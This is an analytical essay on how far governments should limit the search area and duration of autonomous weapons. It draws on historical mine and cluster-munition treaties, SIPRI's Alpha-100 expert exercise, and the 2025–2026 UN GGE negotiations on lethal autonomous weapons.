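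*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, describes a scenario in which two states, Alpha and Beta, are at war along a mountainous border. Alpha detects Beta's forces gathering along 30 to 40 kilometres. Armoured vehicles stand along treelines and in fields, artillery is near high ground, and command posts share sites with civilian buildings. Supplies move through several villages. Alpha thinks an offensive may be coming and has little time to strike before the forces disperse. Fog, smoke and jamming may interfere with its sensors and datalinks.

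Alpha could send an autonomous weapon to find and attack armour, artillery and troop concentrations. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether a person, the weapon or both would judge proportionality, and what would keep that judgement valid immediately before each strike. They also ask whether the weapon would identify troop concentrations by group size alone, and whether Alpha should warn the nearby hamlets.

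Under the ICRC's approach, Alpha would first have to decide whether it could lawfully include the troops as targets, since a gathering of people might be soldiers, villagers or both, and soldiers might surrender. Command posts in civilian buildings are military targets only because of how they are used, so Alpha would have trouble including them as a class. That leaves mainly armour and artillery. Alpha would then have to choose areas where it could foresee the effects of every possible strike, probably several small areas along the treelines and none around the villages.

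Persi Paoli and colleagues test such answers by varying the facts. In the favourable version, civilians are well away from the main military concentrations. In the adverse version, civilian and military vehicles mix on village and farm roads. In the third version, the amount of mixing changes with time and place. A short search of the treelines might be lawful in the first version. In the third, a careful assessment at launch could be right for one field but no longer hold when the weapon reaches the next field an hour later.

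Suppose instead that Alpha follows Sari and leaves the proportionality assessment until the weapon has found a target. The weapon finds a tank beside a farmhouse. If it refers the decision to a person, jamming may cut the link before the answer arrives. If it makes the assessment itself, it needs an ability that Sari says current systems lack. If it is set to break off attacks near buildings, the tank survives, and Beta has a reason to park more tanks beside farmhouses. Fog may also hide people whose presence should stop the attack. Alpha could search more ground this way than under the ICRC's approach, but it might have to give up many of the targets the weapon found.

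Alpha has to verify its targets only as far as is feasible, so the short time available may excuse it from waiting for another surveillance flight, but it does not permit excessive civilian harm. The military advantage is also uncertain, since Alpha does not know whether Beta will attack. If Beta's forces begin to withdraw while the weapon is searching, destroying one of their tanks may bring less advantage than Alpha assumed at launch.

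### How long an assessment stays valid

No treaty specifies how long an assessment made before launch remains valid. Sari notes that researchers at SIPRI treated this as an open question in 2021, along with whether anyone must update the assessment after activation. The ICRC says that changes that undermine the assessment become more likely as the area, the duration and the activity in the area increase, but does not say when an assessment expires.

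Parts of an assessment go out of date at different speeds. The judgement that a type of missile-guidance radar is military by nature may hold for the whole war. The judgement that destroying one will help the attacker may hold only until that night's raid is over, and the judgement that nobody is near it may fail within minutes. If a lawful strike requires all three, the assessment should last only until the first of them expires, unless someone can update it. That might be several hours over empty desert, but beside a village road it could be less than the time the munition takes to arrive.

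A state could object that the law requires only what is feasible, so an old assessment is enough if nobody could have obtained a newer one. This defence is reasonable when communications fail unexpectedly, but weaker when the crew knew before launch that it would receive no new information for nine hours and could have set a shorter period.

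## How wide the limits may become

Since 1907, governments have set numerical limits on weapons that wait for a target. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and many drifted into shipping lanes. The Chinese delegation told the 1907 Hague peace conference that these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, although China had been neutral. Article 1 of the resulting treaty, Hague Convention VIII, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them.

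Britain had wanted to ban drifting mines outright, but other navies wanted a ship under pursuit to be able to drop them in its wake, and an hour was long enough for that. The one-hour limit therefore suited one tactic and one kind of object. In an hour, a mine on a two-knot current drifts less than four kilometres, while a munition flying at 200 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 200 kilometres of its launch point.

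The starting point of the hour is more useful than its length. The hour begins when control is lost, which for a Harpy in its autonomous mode is at launch. The same rule would allow it one hour in the air instead of nine. Article 1 also sets two limits without numbers. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so once it has missed. The nearest equivalent for a search munition would be a rule that it becomes harmless when it leaves its area.

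### Landmines and cluster munitions

The CCW's protocol on landmines, as amended in 1996, sets more detailed limits for mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. At least 90% of scattered anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. The aim was to stop mines from outlasting the battle, since an army can't map scattered mines as precisely as those buried by hand.

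The periods would not restrain a Harpy, whose fuel lasts nine hours rather than 30 days. The failure rates are more relevant. If 10% of munitions failed to destroy themselves, and a crew launched twelve that found no target, the chance of at least one failure would be 72%. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, it would be about 1%. These figures assume that failures are independent, and a faulty batch would fail more often.

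Governments agreed no figures for scattered anti-vehicle mines. The protocol requires these mines to self-destruct or self-neutralise only "to the extent feasible", with a backup that stops the mine from working when it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC has adopted much of this wording for autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise, but omits "to the extent feasible".

A less well-known rule in the same protocol may be the best model for an engagement window. Soldiers may use mines that spray fragments in one direction, such as the Claymore, without a fence for up to 72 hours, but only while the unit that placed them stays close by and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians out.

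In December 1997, 19 months after the 1996 amendment, 122 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC concludes that most states found restrictions insufficient for a weapon set off by its victims. They did, but the treaty is weak evidence that time limits fail in practice, because the amendment had not yet entered into force and much of the harm had come from cheap, hand-laid mines with no self-destruct mechanism.

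The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions limits the number of strikes a single munition can make. It bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions but exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage "a single target object", and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The stated purpose of these conditions is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. BONUS and SMArt 155, with two submunitions each, qualify for the exemption. The CBU-105, with 40, does not, but the United States never joined the treaty.

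The exemption does not limit how far or how long a submunition may search. Nine submunitions with the search area that BAE advertises for BONUS would cover less than a third of a square kilometre, so in 2008 the limit on numbers also kept the area small. A five-kilogram submunition built today with wings and two hours of flight could meet every condition while searching a whole district. The limit on numbers also applies only to what one munition releases, so it would not stop a crew from launching twelve Harpys from the same truck.

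### The Alpha-100 exercise

In Stockholm on 22 and 23 January 2024, SIPRI asked experts to debate specific weapons to find out what limits they would accept today. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024) reports on the exercise and names 22 participants. They included military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, and people from universities, campaign groups and the ICRC. Most specialised in IHL. The participants spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed.

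One of the two imaginary weapons was Alpha-100, a loitering munition for use against tanks and other armoured vehicles. It searches 20 square kilometres for up to two hours, with a top speed of 300 kilometres an hour. Infrared cameras and laser sensors measure an object's shape, heat and height, and software uses hand-written rules to compare these measurements with a library of enemy vehicles. The software can't recognise people and hasn't been trained in what to avoid. An operator can supervise the weapon while communications work, but its main purpose is to attack in places where communications don't work.

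SIPRI then changed the software, the target class and the surroundings.

| Version | Recognition | Target class | Accuracy in open surroundings | Place of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100 | Hand-written rules | Tanks and armoured vehicles | 85% | A combat zone where nobody has seen civilians since the war began |
| Variation 1 | Machine learning | Tanks | 95% | Countryside between two villages |
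| Variation 2 | Machine learning with added criteria | Tanks, and pick-up trucks with a mounted turret | 88% | Around a highway that civilians normally use |

Most participants tolerated the basic version against tanks in areas without civilians, even if nobody could intervene for two hours. Their main reason was that a tank would probably still be a lawful target when the munition reached it. Some wanted to allow only large, stationary and militarily important targets. A few objected to any attack on a crewed tank, because the machine would still be killing people, even if indirectly.

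The group disagreed about the pick-up trucks. Everyone wanted much stricter controls, and more than half thought that nobody should ever design or use an autonomous weapon against objects that are military only by use, location or purpose. The others said that whether to allow this depended on the place, the value of the target and what the army would otherwise use. They were also divided over whether the presence of civilians nearby should rule out an attack. Those who would still allow one suggested a shorter period and a smaller area, or limiting such attacks to high-value targets.

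Opinion was split roughly in half on using machine learning in the weapon, even though it had raised the accuracy from 85% to 95%. Half thought that users could no longer understand the weapon well enough to anticipate what it would do, while the others thought that tight limits on area and time could make up for this. Most agreed that a weapon that keeps learning what to attack after launch should be ruled out, since the user would no longer know what limits applied.

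Many participants called 85% accuracy too low in any circumstances, but an accuracy figure means little without a description of the errors. If the other 15% are tanks that the munition fails to notice, civilians are no worse off. If they are civilian vehicles that it mistakes for tanks, a munition that passes 20 parked cars has a 96% chance of misidentifying at least one. Even at 95% accuracy, the chance is 64%. Some participants asked how the weapon would fail, and would have accepted a 15% failure rate if a failed weapon simply hit the ground.

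According to Bruun, the participants' judgements depended more on combinations of features than on any single feature. For example, they might accept an unpredictable target in predictable surroundings. Most found it problematic or unacceptable once two of the three main variables (the system, the target and the surroundings) were unpredictable.

This is a helpful way to think about the window, but counting variables is too crude as a rule. A Harpy searching a town has a predictable target class and a simple target profile, so only the surroundings are unpredictable. The count alone might permit this use, although many of the participants would have rejected it because of the civilians.

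All three versions of Alpha-100 searched 20 square kilometres for two hours, although SIPRI changed almost everything else about it. Several participants proposed tighter limits on area and time as the remedy for other risks, but nobody had to say whether 30 minutes would have been enough, or whether ten hours over empty ground would have been too long. The exercise is reasonable evidence that a group of mostly legal experts could tolerate a two-hour search for tanks in an empty area, but it doesn't show how much larger an area or longer a search they would have tolerated.

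### Three proposals, over desert and over a town

A munition that searches for air-defence radars for two hours without a link to its crew could be launched once over desert and once over a town. These radars are military by nature, so any disagreement about the two launches would come from the surroundings and from the absence of a person at the moment of the strike.

The ICRC wants to limit all four parts of the engagement window and to allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it, "to the maximum extent feasible". Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

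The desert launch could meet these conditions if the crew had good reason to think that the area was empty. Even a desert may contain civilian objects, such as a pipeline or a herder's well, and the crew might have to draw its area around them. The ICRC would also ask why the munition had no link, given that IAI has developed one for the Harpy. The launch over the town would be unlawful under the ICRC's proposed rules even if it lasted five minutes. Evacuating the residents might not change that, since the houses would still be civilian objects.

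Bode and Watts would go further by requiring a person to assess and control each targeting decision directly and in real time. Under that rule, the crew could not use the munition over the desert either, however empty it was. They would need a weapon like the Harop, which could still attack a radar in the town, subject to an attacker's ordinary duties, because a person would be judging what was beside the radar.

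Under the strictest rule, a person would have to assess every strike, so the separate proposed ban on autonomous use in populated areas would seem redundant. That ban and the proposed limits on area and duration are probably best read as extra protection in case governments reject the strictest rule or an operator's link fails.

Other participants in the SIPRI exercise preferred to let commanders decide case by case. The United States has taken a similar position on populated areas. According to Bruun, it told the GGE in March 2023 that keeping autonomous weapons out of these areas could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective", because a more accurate weapon with a smaller warhead might endanger fewer civilians than the alternatives.

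A commander with this freedom could approve the desert launch quickly. The decision about the town would depend on the radars' military value, what stood around them and which other weapons were available. If the radars protected a missile battery that was firing on another city, the commander might accept a considerable risk. The commander's care might also determine whether the weapon searched the whole town for two hours or one industrial estate for ten minutes.

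| Proposal | Two-hour radar search over desert | The same search over a town |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Allowed if the area is free of civilians and civilian objects, with supervision where feasible | Forbidden, however short |
| Bode and Watts | Forbidden unless a person assesses each strike | Forbidden unless a person assesses each strike |
| Case by case | Probably allowed | Depends on the radars, the surroundings and the alternatives |

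The American argument is reasonable if the only alternative is an artillery barrage, because a munition that dives at one radar may well kill fewer people. But the comparison should include every weapon the army has. The autonomous munition's main advantage over a Harop is that it still works when the enemy jams the link, which is a military benefit, not a humanitarian one.

The desert is a hard case for Bode and Watts. If reconnaissance has shown that the only transmitters for 50 kilometres belong to the enemy, a person who approves each dive may have little to add. Their rule is still easier to apply than the ICRC's, because nobody has to decide whether the desert is empty enough. It would also prevent the gradual widening of limits that they fear. But an army would have to give up a weapon where it is least likely to hurt civilians, and the armies that rely on such weapons are unlikely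 to agree.

### The UN text

The draft of 18 December 2025 by the GGE on LAWS included all four parts of the engagement window. Under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Other measures called for a defined perimeter and barred a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

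The draft was weaker than that list suggests, because it said only that states "should" ensure these measures, while it introduced its prohibitions with "It is prohibited". Its only test for whether a limit was narrow enough was the word "adequately". A crew that sent twelve munitions to search a province for nine hours would have limited the targets, the period, the area and the number of strikes. Whether it had complied would depend on how well anyone could foresee the effects, which is the question on which the ICRC and the United States disagree.

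The same draft would have restricted these weapons to "military objects". The first protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses the term "military objectives", so the draft's phrase was ambiguous. A requisitioned truck might count as a military object while soldiers were using it. The ICRC read the provision as restricting the weapons to military objectives by nature, which would exclude the truck.

By July 2026 the restriction had been removed, and the measures on human judgement and control were in paragraph 36. In August, the ICRC urged governments to keep the detail in paragraph 36(a) to (d), which it considered practical guidance. It also proposed a new subparagraph to limit use to "military objectives by nature", this time using that phrase. It argued that the report should do more than restate existing law.

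The GGE adopted its report in September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement among nearly 130 countries a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the text did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, described the report as heavily watered down and said Russia and the United States had been gradually weakening it.

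These verdicts cover the whole report, so they don't show how much of the detail in paragraph 36 remained after the last week. If Løvold is right about the direction of the changes, the ICRC probably didn't get its restriction to military objectives by nature. The report is not a treaty, so even the strongest wording in paragraph 36 would not by itself require an army to shorten a search.

The CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November could have started turning the elements into law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged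 that people might view it less favourably.

In Løvold's account of the last night, the text on the screen at about two in the morning would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The details deserve some caution, because Løvold's employer campaigns for a treaty and the meeting was closed. The outcome, however, matches the Associated Press report.

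The second deletion matters more for the engagement window, because limits on area and time are restrictions and the mandate no longer provides for any. An earlier version, from Thursday evening, had suggested that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". A general duty to limit a search can be presented as a clarification of existing law, but a maximum number of hours would be a new rule, because no existing rule contains one. The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block such a rule until 2028 and afterwards.

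### Recall links and self-destruction

A recall link lets a person cancel an attack after launch. It would make a wide window less dangerous, because the crew could act on a ceasefire or a report that refugees had entered the area. The link need not carry video, since a munition that only receives a recall signal does not give away its position and needs a much simpler radio than one that sends pictures. Without video, though, the crew would have to learn about the refugees from another source.

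If the munition receives no signal, the crew may be content for it to continue, or the enemy may be jamming a recall order. The designers have to decide in advance which of the two to assume.

If the munition carries on when it loses its signal, the enemy can't stop it by jamming, but its own crew can't stop it either. The enemy can therefore choose when a supervised weapon becomes one that nobody controls. If the munition breaks off instead, civilians are safer, but any enemy with a strong enough jammer can defeat it. Armies want autonomous weapons largely because they keep working under jamming, so they have a strong reason to let the munition carry on. An operator could supervise Alpha-100, for example, when communications worked, but SIPRI designed it mainly for places where they didn't.

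As a compromise, the munition could require fresh permission at regular intervals, say every 15 minutes, and stop attacking if none arrived. A two-hour search would become eight short ones, each requiring a new decision by the crew. Jamming could then leave the munition uncontrolled for at most 15 minutes. The permission would need a code that the enemy couldn't forge. The crew would also have to check for changes during each interval, because renewing permission automatically would amount to approving the full two-hour search at the start.

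Participants in the SIPRI exercise disagreed about how much supervision to require. Many wanted a person to be able to cancel an attack until the last minute. Others considered supervision desirable where feasible but not legally required, provided that users could still exercise judgement about the situation. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS left the choice open by saying that states were to make sure that a weapon could be deactivated in time "and/or" that it could destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Read literally, this wording would allow a timer alone even where a recall link was feasible. The ICRC would accept a timer only as a substitute for such a link.

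Self-destruction needs no communications link, so jamming doesn't affect it. When it works, it prevents a weapon with a two-hour search limit from striking after the two hours are up, but it doesn't prevent a wrong strike before then. The ICRC accordingly holds that a feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions.

The mechanism can also create a danger. A munition that explodes in the air scatters fragments over whatever is below, and one that neutralises its fuse and falls leaves explosives on the ground, where someone could find them. Either is probably acceptable over the desert, but over the town the crew would need somewhere safe to send the munition, such as a lake or a designated field, and the munition would have to be able to get there at the end of its flight.

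If an aircraft's self-destruct mechanism fails, its search still ends when the fuel runs out, whereas a mine can stay active for another ten years. The aircraft's unexploded warhead can still kill whoever disturbs it, so self-destruction in searching munitions is mainly a way to dispose of the warhead safely. Fuel or a timer ends the search, and only a person with a working link can end it early because of something the crew didn't foresee.

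### Why there are no hours or square kilometres

Neither the three proposals nor the December draft sets a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. Bruun attributes this mainly to the "context-dependency problem", meaning that states find it hard to name limits in the abstract because the right ones depend on the weapon and the place. In the encounter model, too, the danger depends on the place, and a minute over a town can be more dangerous than hours over open sea.

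The treaties on mines and cluster munitions avoided this problem by setting numerical limits on the weapon itself. An inspector can test whether a mine destroys itself within 30 days or count the submunitions in a shell. Flight time can be limited in the same way, because designers can build in a maximum that no crew can exceed. Area is different because a crew enters new coordinates before each launch, so an inspector who examines the munition in a warehouse learns only how large an area it could search.

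Publishing a number also has drawbacks. If a treaty set a maximum of two hours, enemy radar crews would know how long to stay silent after detecting a launch. Commanders might treat two hours as officially safe and stop asking whether 20 minutes would do. Governments would also probably choose a figure that suited the weapons they already owned. Countries with shells such as SMArt 155 pressed for the exemption in the cluster munitions treaty, and their shells then met its terms comfortably. If Harpy users took part in negotiating a limit by consensus, it might well be nine hours.

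The missing numbers are a fairly small weakness in the ICRC's proposal. Its rule against use near civilians excludes the most dangerous launches, however long they last, so the limits on area and time only have to deal with the rest. Numbers matter even less in Bode and Watts's proposal, because a person would assess each strike. The December text had no such rule. It called on states to limit the duration but set no maximum, and any munition that runs on fuel already has a limited duration.

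The 72-hour rule for directional mines suggests a way to set numerical limits that vary by place. Governments could agree that a munition may search land without supervision for no more than, say, 30 minutes after the crew last observed the area, and only if the crew saw no civilians there. They could allow longer at sea and prohibit unsupervised search over towns. The 30-minute figure would be partly arbitrary, and nobody has yet done the work to defend it. SIPRI could begin by rerunning its exercise with only Alpha-100's time limit changed, raising it from ten minutes to ten hours and recording when each participant objects.
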